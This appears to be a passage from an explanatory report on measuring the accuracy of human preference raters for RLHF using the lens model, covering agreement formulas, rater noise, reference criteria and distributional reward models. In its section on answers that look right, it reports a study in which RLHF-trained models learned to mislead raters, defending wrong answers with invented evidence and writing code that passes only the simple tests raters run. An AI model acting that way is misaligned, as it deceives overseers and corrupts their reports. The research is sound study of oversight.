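The formula comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The variables have opposite signs in a fraction of cases equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. When r is zero, the angle is 90 degrees, so the rater picks the better response half the time.

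| Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.36 | 62% |
| 0.48 | 66% |
| 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

This gives the 66 per cent reported earlier for Ana, Ben and Carla, whose achievement is 0.48. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.44 for tasks without practice, which corresponds to about 65 per cent. If R_e is 0.80, a rater who used the listed cues perfectly would be right in only 80 per cent of pairs.

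The formula assumes that small differences in quality are common and large ones rare. This assumption is wrong if every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer and only correctness counts. E then takes only two values, and a correlation of 0.48 gives an agreement of 71 per cent instead of 66. A researcher who has the reference labels should report the observed agreement and use the conversion only to compare that agreement with results from other studies.

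Correlating the labels gives a lower number than correlating the hidden judgments. If A and B are equally likely to be better, 66 per cent agreement gives a correlation of 0.32 between the two columns of zeros and ones. Comparing this figure with the averages from the psychology literature would make preference raters look much worse than other judges, but most of the gap comes from the detail lost in reducing judgments to binary labels.

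Linear regression on the zeros and ones shrinks the other terms too. In Ana's case, with normally distributed cues, R_e falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and R_s from 0.60 to 0.48, while G stays at 1. The product of these three terms is 0.31, slightly less than the correlation of 0.32, so C comes out at about 0.02, although Ana uses nothing beyond the listed cues. The error is small here, which fits Hamm and Yang's finding that the logistic version explains only slightly more of the achievement.

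### Weights divided by noise

A choice model cannot measure how much a rater cares about a cue in absolute terms. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from Gumbel noise with an adjustable scale, τ. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

Doubling every cue weight and τ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels determine only the ratio of the weights to the noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same equivalence between multiplying the reward by a constant and changing the "temperature", the amount of randomness in the choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead uses a "rationality parameter", which is higher for people who choose less randomly.

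If one rater's estimated weights are all half as large as another's, the first rater may care less about every cue, or may care just as much but make more careless choices. No number of labels on new pairs can distinguish these explanations. Researchers can still estimate G from choices because the noise divides all the weights equally, which leaves their proportions unchanged.

Developers can also estimate R_s, but it is harder to interpret because it falls both when raters choose carelessly and when they rely on unlisted cues. Developers should respond very differently to these two causes, since a steady preference for an unlisted cue such as humour may be a valid judgment.

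Pooling labels from many people adds another source of apparent noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the randomness in the formula to differences between people, since each label comes from a randomly drawn rater and raters have different biases. Suppose that half of the raters always prefer bullet points and the other half always prefer plain paragraphs. Every rater is perfectly consistent, but a single regression on the pooled labels will give bullet points a weight of zero and show a lot of noise. According to the survey for economists, pooling estimates a single score that depends partly on who was in the sample, not a neutral human preference.

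A researcher who knows which rater produced each label can fit separate weights for each rater, but this takes many labels per person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes a method that needs fewer, called low-rank reward modeling. It learns a small set of scoring functions from everyone's labels and represents each rater as a weighted mixture of them, which leaves far fewer weights to estimate per rater. But the learned functions may not match recognizable features such as length or accuracy, so the researcher may still struggle to explain what a rater is doing wrong.

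### What repeated pairs add

Showing raters some of the same pairs twice separates carelessness from unlisted cues. A rater's taste for humour will affect both choices in the same way, while a lapse of attention will usually affect only one. On the hidden scale, the noise u is the sum of a stable part and a fresh part that is new each time. The retest reliability of the hidden judgments is the share of their variance that is stable.

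Suppose a rater has an R_s of 0.6 and a retest reliability of 0.64. The variance of the rater's judgments then has three parts:

| Part of the variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the listed cues | 0.6² | 0.36 |
| Stable but unexplained | 0.64 − 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Inconsistency | 1 − 0.64 | 0.36 |

If the developer could average many independent judgments of each pair by this rater, the inconsistency would disappear. The listed cues would then explain 0.36 out of 0.64, and R_s would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. The remaining 0.28 comes from stable habits that the listed cues don't capture, so R_s would still be below 1.

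With preference labels, the retest reliability must be estimated from the share of repeated pairs on which the rater makes the same choice. The formula for agreement also applies here, in reverse: r = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2)). A reliability of 0.64 corresponds to the same choice in 72 per cent of repeats. Ana has the same R_s but a reliability of only 0.36, so she would repeat 62 per cent of her choices. The two raters differ by ten percentage points. With 100 repeated pairs, the standard error of each figure is nearly five points, so a researcher could easily confuse the two raters. With 400 pairs, the standard error is below two and a half points.

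Repeats have to be far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember the first choice, since memory would make the rater look more consistent than they are. But if the gap is too long, a change in the instructions or the rater's standards will count as inconsistency. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that vendors typically deliver preference data in weekly batches and use the first weeks for calibration. Repeats within a batch would measure lapses, and repeats across batches would also include the effects of new instructions.

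The second showing should also swap the positions of the two responses, at least for some pairs. A rater who always picks the response on the left will pick the same response again if the order stays the same, and the other response if the order is swapped. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) includes swapped pairs in a study of answers that people and language models wrote from retrieved documents. The researchers formed 975 pairs of answers and added the reverse order for about a third of them. Five workers judged each questionnaire. Swapped pairs show whether position affects choices on average, but they measure a worker's own consistency only if that worker judged both orders.

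A flexible model can also set a lower limit on the stable part without repeats. Under the normal assumption, an R_s of 0.6 means that the listed cues predict about 70 per cent of the rater's choices and explain 0.36 of the variance. If a neural network trained on the same rater's labels predicts 75 per cent of new choices, its R is about 0.71 and it explains about 0.50 of the variance. At least 0.14 of the variance is therefore stable but not captured by the listed cues. Methods that discover cues automatically could then help identify what the network picked up. If the network predicted no more than 70 per cent, that would prove little, because it may have had too few examples.

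### When correctness is missing from the cue list

The obvious cues in a chatbot response, such as words, headings, links and hedging phrases, are easy to count. Correctness is much harder to measure, and it is often what the developer cares about most. If correctness is the criterion, the researcher cannot also use it as a cue, because the regression would then predict the criterion from itself.

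In this situation a competent rater's skill ends up in C. For example, a rater who knows some chemistry might compare answers to chemistry questions. The listed cues might predict correctness poorly (R_e = 0.3) but the rater's choices fairly well (R_s = 0.6), with G at 0.5. The first part of the equation is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.09, which alone would make the rater right in 53 per cent of pairs. If the rater is actually right in 66 per cent, r_a is 0.48. The term containing C must be the remaining 0.39, so C is about 0.51.

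This rater lets style influence the choices but also recognises correct chemistry, and that knowledge accounts for most of the achievement. Someone who looked only at G would miss this and send the rater for retraining.

A C well above or below zero also shows that part of what looks like noise is stable, because fresh noise can correlate with the truth only by accident in a small sample. In the variance split above, the stable part makes up 0.28 of the 0.64 that the cues leave unexplained, so C cannot exceed the square root of 0.28/0.64, or 0.66. If C is zero, the rater may be careless or may have a consistent taste for something unrelated to quality.

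How reassuring a positive C is depends on the criterion. If the criterion is an expert panel's verdict, and both the panel and the rater like confident prose, their shared taste will raise C just as shared knowledge would. C can also be negative. If a rater finds confident answers convincing on a topic where those answers are more often wrong, the rater will do worse than the listed cues predict.

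The listed weights describe a rater's choices but don't show how the rater made them. In *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) apply the mathematics of the lens model to choosing the better of two alternatives. They compare weighted sums with shortcuts such as "take the best", in which people decide by the most predictive cue that distinguishes the options and ignore the rest. The sensible rules disagreed in only 8 to 30 per cent of the cases they examined. A weighted sum could therefore be quite a good fit for the choices of a rater who checks for factual errors and looks at style only when there are none.

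### A full decomposition for language models

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives all the terms of the equation for judges of text, but the judges are language models. The models read German chat messages and answer whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The correct answer is known for all 300 messages, and the cues are 34 measurable properties such as word length, sentence structure and the use of dashes. The lens model results are in an appendix.

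The cues predicted authorship with an R_e of 0.56 in the data used to fit the regression, but only 0.40 in cross-validation, which tests the weights on messages not used to fit them. A large drop is unsurprising with 34 cues and only 300 messages.

Most of the models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, weighted the cues in the wrong direction. Their cross-validated G was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus. Human messages in this collection contained more long words and more adjectives, but several of the models treated both as signs of AI authorship. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a G of 0.37. Before post-training, Qwen3's G was already −0.53, while the other raw models had values between −0.28 and −0.04.

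Laubrock also asked models whether hotel reviews were genuine. With 15 cues, R_e was again 0.56, and it fell only to 0.55 in cross-validation. G ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. Post-training lowered it from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3. After post-training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no relation to whether a review was genuine. They ignored the best single cue, the use of words such as "I" and "my", which was more common in the deceptive reviews.

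A judge with a G of zero gets nothing from the listed cues, while one with a strongly negative G would often do better by reversing its answers. Majority voting among several such judges would make the verdicts worse, because it removes the noise and leaves the reversed weights. Laubrock's results do not show that human preference raters have negative values, because authorship is an unusual question, the messages were short, and the students who wrote the human messages were asked to cover current topics. But developers increasingly use language models to produce preference labels, and the same calculation would work for those models.

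Estimating the terms would be easier for language models than for people. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which gives researchers a graded judgment for every case and lets them use ordinary regression. They can also look inside the model. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of language models and found that the probes could distinguish human from AI texts well. The models therefore had the information but failed to use it properly in their answers. With a human rater, researchers see only the choice and have to guess whether the rater missed a cue or noticed it and drew the wrong conclusion.

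### What a dataset needs

No published study appears to have run the full decomposition on human preference raters. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the equation is used less often than the lens model, and preference researchers have mostly studied one side of the lens. Outside preference rating, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to check whether language models and organizations weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

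The closest work on human raters is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It analyzes 29,347 responses and 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset in which people talked to several language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. For each feature of a response, such as its length, Chen and colleagues subtract the average for all the responses to the same prompt. This serves the same purpose for groups of up to four responses as taking differences does for pairs. They then estimate how strongly each feature is associated with the scores, and compare the results with what people said they wanted and with the qualities they perceived. The study has no independent record of which response was better, so it yields the rater's half of the lens but not achievement, G or C with respect to such a criterion.

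PRISM also shows why the number of labels per rater matters. The median participant had six conversations. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features, but subtracting the averages left only about 15 independent comparisons per person. People differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but the researchers could estimate individual weights only poorly. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved it by 1.11 points.

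Too few labels make a rater's weights look worse than they are, because chance distorts the estimates of those weights. Suppose a rater with an R_s of 0.6 weighs 12 cues in exactly the right proportions. Even if the researcher knew the criterion's weights perfectly, the estimated G would be only about 0.85 with 100 labels and about 0.98 with 1,000. A study of cancer referrals that Hamm and two colleagues describe in the 2017 newsletter has over 200 family doctors, each judging a little over 40 cases. That is enough data to compare groups of doctors, but probably too little to estimate each doctor's weights reliably.

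A full decomposition therefore needs four things: an identity for each rater, several hundred or more labels from each, a few hundred repeated pairs, and a criterion that does not depend on the raters. No public dataset is known to have all four. PRISM identifies its raters but lacks the other three. The crowdsourcing study of retrieved answers has several workers per pair and some swapped pairs, but it left out factual correctness because checking it would have required comparing each answer closely with its sources. According to Lambert, the largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections, and no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

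The effort would be modest for a company that already employs raters. Each rater would need about 47 hours, a little over a working week, to judge a thousand different pairs and 400 repeats at two minutes each. The company would already have the raters' identities, at least through its vendor, and could hide the repeats among ordinary tasks. Establishing the criterion would take the most effort, because someone has to determine which response in each pair is really better without relying on the same kind of judgment the study is meant to test.

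## What counts as the right answer, and how far it can be predicted

A label is right or wrong only relative to a criterion, and preference projects can choose among several. Suppose a high-school student asks a college-advice chatbot how to pay for university. Response A explains the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families, and response B leaves it out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use a similar case in *Distributional Preference Learning* to study raters who want different things.

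The developer could ask which response gets the facts right, or which one its own staff or an outside expert would choose. It could ask which one the rater would choose after careful thought, or which one most customers prefer. It could also wait to see which one left students better able to pay for their studies. These criteria can conflict. Both responses may be factually correct, while company guidelines favour the shorter one. Most customers may come from wealthier families and prefer B, while the few who qualify for the grant gain far more from A than the others lose by reading about it.

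The later outcome is closest to what the student needs, but it takes time to observe and depends on many things besides the response. The other criteria are easier to obtain. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a common assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under this assumption, a rater who prefers B has made no mistake, even if 80 per cent of people prefer A.

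Raters sometimes have no considered view of their own to compare their labels with, so even this seemingly modest criterion can fail. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research that includes the political scientist Philip Converse's work. In 1964, Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters usually have real preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. If a rater has no view on such a question, the label can't be right or wrong by this criterion.

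### When a label can be wrong

Which criterion applies depends on why the developer hired raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, much as a jury or a small legislature would.

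| Role of the rater | Criterion | When a label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's judgment | The developer would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | The facts favour the other response |
| Evidence about preferences | The spread of views in a population | The rater misreports a view, or misjudges what others think |
| Authority | No standard outside the raters' decision | Only if the rater slips or misreads the task |

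Researchers can estimate the whole lens model equation for the first two rows. For evidence about preferences, whether there is a criterion depends on how the question is worded. A survey can provide one if raters are asked to predict what most people would find offensive. If they are asked what offends them personally, a survey can show whether they are typical, but being untypical is not an error. Under the authority model, the lens has no left side, so achievement, matching and task predictability have no meaning, though a researcher can still estimate a rater's cue weights and policy fit.

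OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent. Under the normal assumption used earlier, that requires an achievement of about 0.71. Such a cut-off makes sense for extension, but it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to learn what the public thinks, because it removes people who disagree with the researchers.

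In practice, projects mix the roles. InstructGPT's raters also had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an instruction like this leaves raters unsure whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each applies their own reading with perfect consistency, they would have a high R_s and a low G in the lens model equation, like raters who weigh the evidence badly, but here the fault lies in the instructions.

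Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, and whether a song lyric is offensive depends on community standards. The chatbot's tone is largely up to the developer, but the public should decide whether the chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. A single label for "the better response" combines all of these, so a rater's achievement on it means little until the developer has decided how much each quality counts. Separate labels cost more, and the developer still has to combine them into one reward, but the full decomposition would at least apply cleanly to the factual part.

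### A ceiling for perfect raters

Once there is a criterion, R_e limits how well a rater can do with the listed cues. At an R_e of 0.6, a rater who uses only those cues, and uses them perfectly, agrees with the criterion on about 70 per cent of pairs.

If a developer finds 30 per cent of labels wrong in this case, retraining the raters or hiring more of them would not help, because flawless raters with the same cues would all give the same label.

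The ceiling rises if raters can find out more about the same responses. Suppose a search engine gives them a cue that is uncorrelated with the others and explains another 28 per cent of the variance in the criterion. R_e² then rises from 0.36 to 0.64, R_e from 0.6 to 0.8, and the best possible agreement from 70 to 80 per cent.

R_e therefore depends on the raters' working conditions as well as the task. If a researcher lists "passes every test" as a cue for code quality, R_e will be close to 1, but a rater who cannot run the tests cannot use that cue. The list should include only cues that raters can discover in the time they have. Some of what raters know will still be left off the list, so a rater with relevant knowledge can exceed the ceiling set by R_e through C.

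R_e can be low because the responses don't reveal what matters, because people want different things, or because the reference labels contain errors, and each cause needs its own remedy.

### Answers that look right

The best evidence on hidden quality comes from studies in which researchers already knew the right answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested raters on outputs from small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see which answer a model had chosen and its argument for that choice. In the coding task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

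| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Coding, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their outputs more often. Training with the first reward for the reading task raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests raters tended to try.

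An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing, but it doesn't show that raters' judgments correlated negatively with the truth. Raters who approve most answers in a mostly wrong set can do worse than a coin flip even if their judgments are unrelated to correctness. A correlation doesn't measure this kind of bias, just as it doesn't measure the bias of the rater who marks every response two points too high.

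The models in this experiment are old and small, but the mechanism matters for any estimate of R_e. Before training, a tidy argument may have been a fairly good sign of a correct answer. Training then produced wrong answers with tidy arguments, which made tidiness a weaker sign of correctness. So R_e can fall during a project even if the raters and instructions stay the same, because training changes the responses being rated. A developer has to measure R_e again on new outputs.

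Wen and colleagues also report correlations that nearly amount to a lens model analysis. Raters' judgments of programs correlated 0.49 with correctness, 0.59 with whether the program passed the two simplest tests, and 0.63 with one another. If correctness were all the raters' judgments had in common, two raters would correlate only about 0.49², or 0.24. They must have shared something else, most likely the habit of trying a few simple tests. Collecting more labels from such raters would give a more precise estimate of how a program does on simple tests.

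Voting also helped less than expected in a larger study at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. The workers could search the web, and more careful raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. Single workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time. Majority votes, which averaged between five and six workers, were right 80.6 per cent of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a vote of five would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, so some sentences evidently misled most of the workers who checked them.

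### Giving raters more to go on

If raters can't see quality, the obvious remedy is to show them more information. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7 per cent of the time on its own, and tested nine ways of presenting its output to raters. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Only showing web search results with selected quotations, without any AI reasoning or verdict, clearly helped. It raised single raters' accuracy on these sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent.

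The reason appears when the sentences are split by whether the fact-checker's verdict was correct. Where it was correct, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5 per cent without quotations and 64.0 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the verdict was correct, but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. In lens model terms, the quotations raised R_e by adding useful cues. The verdict added a cue that raters weighted too heavily, which lowers G where the AI is unreliable.

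Using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high, and otherwise a vote of raters who had seen quotations, gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent. Using unaided raters' votes instead gave 89.3 per cent, but those votes came from an earlier round, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a later round, the raters, who were more practised by then, were right 82.7 per cent of the time without help. Quotations then made no significant difference, and showing raters the verdict with the reasoning and a confidence score lowered their accuracy.

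Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repeated the exercise on a wider range of tasks. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with reference answers, including factual questions, possible deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. They chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores are lower than they would be for everyday responses. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent.

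The researchers then tried two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, or Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Committee accuracy was 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's help and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's, so overall accuracy seemed to change little. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy was 36.7 per cent without help and 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions. The figures for Gemini were similar, at 36.2 and 21.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the differences.

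For preference data, this pattern is worse than the small change in overall accuracy suggests. Developers who already use AI judges need people mainly for the cases those judges get wrong. People who rely on the AI are less likely to correct its mistakes, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn more of those mistakes.

Help from AI worked much better in a study of experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, most of them sentences in which the researchers had planted an error. The specialists knew their full pay depended on such tests, but working alone they got only 60.8 per cent right. Over four rounds, AI agents then challenged the existing labels with evidence, and the specialists ruled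 on each challenge. Accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent.

The specialists gave their own labels first and then compared two sets of reasons, which may have kept them from simply accepting the AI's answer. The agents also became stronger from round to round, so they probably account for much of the improvement. The study still shows that most of the specialists' initial errors came from lacking evidence they had no time to find, rather than from being unable to recognise a good case.

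### Errors in the reference labels

On the hidden claims, a flawless rater would have agreed with the specialists' first answers only 60.8 per cent of the time, yet many projects would have treated those answers as the truth. Measurement error in the criterion lowers R_e and makes good raters look less accurate than they are.

With two possible labels, the effect is easy to calculate. If a rater is right with probability p and the reference label is wrong with probability e, independently of the rater, they agree with probability

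p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10 per cent of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect rater will match the reference in 90 per cent of cases, and a rater who is right 80 per cent of the time will match it in 74 per cent. Shi and colleagues accepted data sets whose reference labels were at least 90 per cent accurate, so some of the apparent human and AI errors in their study may be errors in the reference.

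More reference labels help if these errors are random, because separate experts' mistakes can cancel out, but not if the experts share a bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard distinction from measurement theory between a reliable measure, which gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one, which measures what it is supposed to. A panel that always prefers long answers is reliable, but its verdicts are not a valid measure of accuracy, and raters who share its preference will look more accurate than they are. To detect this, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as running the code or finding out what happened to the user.

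### When people want different things

A question can also have no single best answer because people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2.

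The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

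MultiPref also contained many disagreements about how and when a chatbot should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, contrary to the usual assumption that it is noise.

The conclusion is plausible, but these data can't fully establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. If one response is much longer than the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split, but one rater may just have been careless. The share of disputed pairs can't show whether raters differ in taste or make mistakes either. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that five raters of summaries of Reddit posts disagreed on 49 per cent of pairs. Five raters with identical tastes who each made random mistakes on 13 per cent of pairs would disagree on about half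 of them. Only repeated judgments by the same person can separate lasting differences in taste from random mistakes.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that divides labelling errors into those due to the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the rater, and circumstances such as fatigue. One version assumes a single true label for each item, and another lets the true label differ between raters. The paper also proposes a diagnostic for which version fits a data set better, and demonstrates it on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It would be useful to run the diagnostic on preference labels.

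Differing tastes limit R_e more under some criteria than others. Suppose 70 per cent of users want a short answer to some question and 30 per cent want a long one. If the criterion is what the majority prefers, a rater can be right every time, but if it is what the particular user wants, a rater who sees only the prompt can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The ceiling is the same for an R_e of 0.6, but here the rater would have to know who was asking to raise it, and a search engine would not help.

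Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers object to the idea of rater error in such cases. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help plan a video game about overthrowing the government, calling the minority's label an error assumes the majority is right. They are right about questions the developer has left to the raters' own values. A lens model analysis of those labels should cover only how raters use the cues, without comparing their labels to a correct answer.

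Some disagreements between raters still have a right answer. A response that gives the wrong dose is wrong even if half of the raters like it. If a developer decides that the chatbot will refuse certain requests, a label that contradicts this policy is also an error under the extension model. It is an error only because the developer chose that policy, and the developer remains responsible for the choice.

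If the differences are legitimate, the developer can train a reward model that takes the user's identity into account. Dong and colleagues compared several such methods and found that a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, while a method that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6 per cent. But personalization also lowered performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20 per cent. A model that can learn that a user likes short answers may also learn to reward whatever else that user happened to choose.

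### Ties, abstentions and checked rewards

According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human preference data sets rarely let raters express indifference, because a tie seems to contain no useful information. But a forced choice can be worse than no information, because a rater who can't tell which of two dates is correct may pick the longer or more confident response. If many raters do this, the error will be systematic, and the reward model will learn to favor length and confidence.

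*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for auditing model responses. Raters see a reference answer next to two anonymous responses and can choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". They judge correctness first, and consider length, fluency and formatting only if the responses are otherwise equal. The reference answer raises R_e, and the extra options keep raters from voting on style when a pair is undecidable.

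Abstention also has a drawback. If raters skip all the hard pairs, the reward model will still score those responses, using what it learned from easier ones. It is therefore better to send skipped pairs to an expert or an automatic check than to throw them away.

The automatic checks that developers use for code and mathematics can have the same weakness as a rater. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the coding reward used only the two simplest tests, so the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests. An automatic check removes the ceiling only if it measures the criterion better than the rater could.

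### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent real disagreement between raters. In the example of the student who asks about paying for university, suppose 80 per cent of raters come from wealthier families and lose one point of benefit from reading about the Pell Grant in response A, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Response A is better by 3.2 points on average, but B wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores B higher by 1.39 points.

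More labels would not fix this. If the low-income students gained only two points, B would be better on average by 0.4 points, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when something outside the data affects raters' choices, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response has the higher average benefit. With many responses, standard training ranks them by the average share of comparisons each wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

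Their remedy for hidden disagreement is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and trains on the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a value on the standard normal scale into a probability. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92 per cent of the time. If both are 2, it predicts 64 per cent. A wide spread warns the developer that the score depends on something the model cannot see.

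Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They withheld this difference from the model and calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, and the drop for the combined labels showed that information was missing. A version that predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores gave lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the values changed between versions but the combined data had the lowest r² in both, that drop is more informative than any single value.

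If the criterion is what each rater personally wanted, r² resembles the square of R_e. But careless choices also widen the predicted spread, and the model's output does not separate them from differences in values. A low r² indicates that a single score fits the labels badly, but the developer still has to find out why.

The spread can also be used to make training more cautious. The researchers compared safe and harmful responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1 per cent of prompts. Ranking responses instead by the bottom 1 per cent of the distribution from the fixed-score version cut this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. This works because a response that some raters would find terrible gets a low score even if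 others love it. For the Pell Grant, the same caution could favour leaving the information out or including it, depending on whose loss is larger.

More detailed labels make the spread easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-spread model on every rater's label, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. They then tested how well it identified pairs on which raters had strongly opposed preferences, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref it scored 0.62, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority votes, and both models predicted 66 per cent of individual choices. A version like the earlier one, which used only which response won, scored 0.55 and predicted 53 per cent of choices. Even the best of these models misses many disputes, so a developer who can afford several raters per pair should keep their separate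 answers.

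## Policy capturing: which features raters reward

Researchers can estimate how much weight a rater gives each cue using only the rater's judgments and the cue values, without deciding which judgments are right. Psychologists call this method policy capturing. The rater's policy is the set of weights, which researchers infer from the judgments instead of asking the rater to describe it.

### How to capture a policy

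The researcher first lists the cues that might matter, often after interviewing people who do the job, and then assembles cases for them to judge. The researcher can invent these cases, for example by writing chatbot responses that are long or short, formal or casual, with or without sources, and with or without a visible mistake. Using every combination, which is called a factorial design, gives 16 responses. If a rater's marks average 6.5 for the eight responses with sources and 5.0 for the eight without, sources add about 1.5 points to that rater's marks. Length, tone and mistakes can't explain the gap, because both groups have the same mix of them. The number of combinations doubles with every cue, so eleven cues would require 2,048 responses. Researchers can then use a balanced selection instead.

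The other way is to sample real cases. Real responses with sources also tend to be longer, so comparing average ratings would attribute some of the effect of length to sources. A regression can separate the two effects if the sample includes enough long responses without sources and short ones with them.

Each judge decides many cases, and the researcher usually fits a separate regression to each judge's decisions. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reviewed 143 studies of this kind, which typically used about 50 cases.

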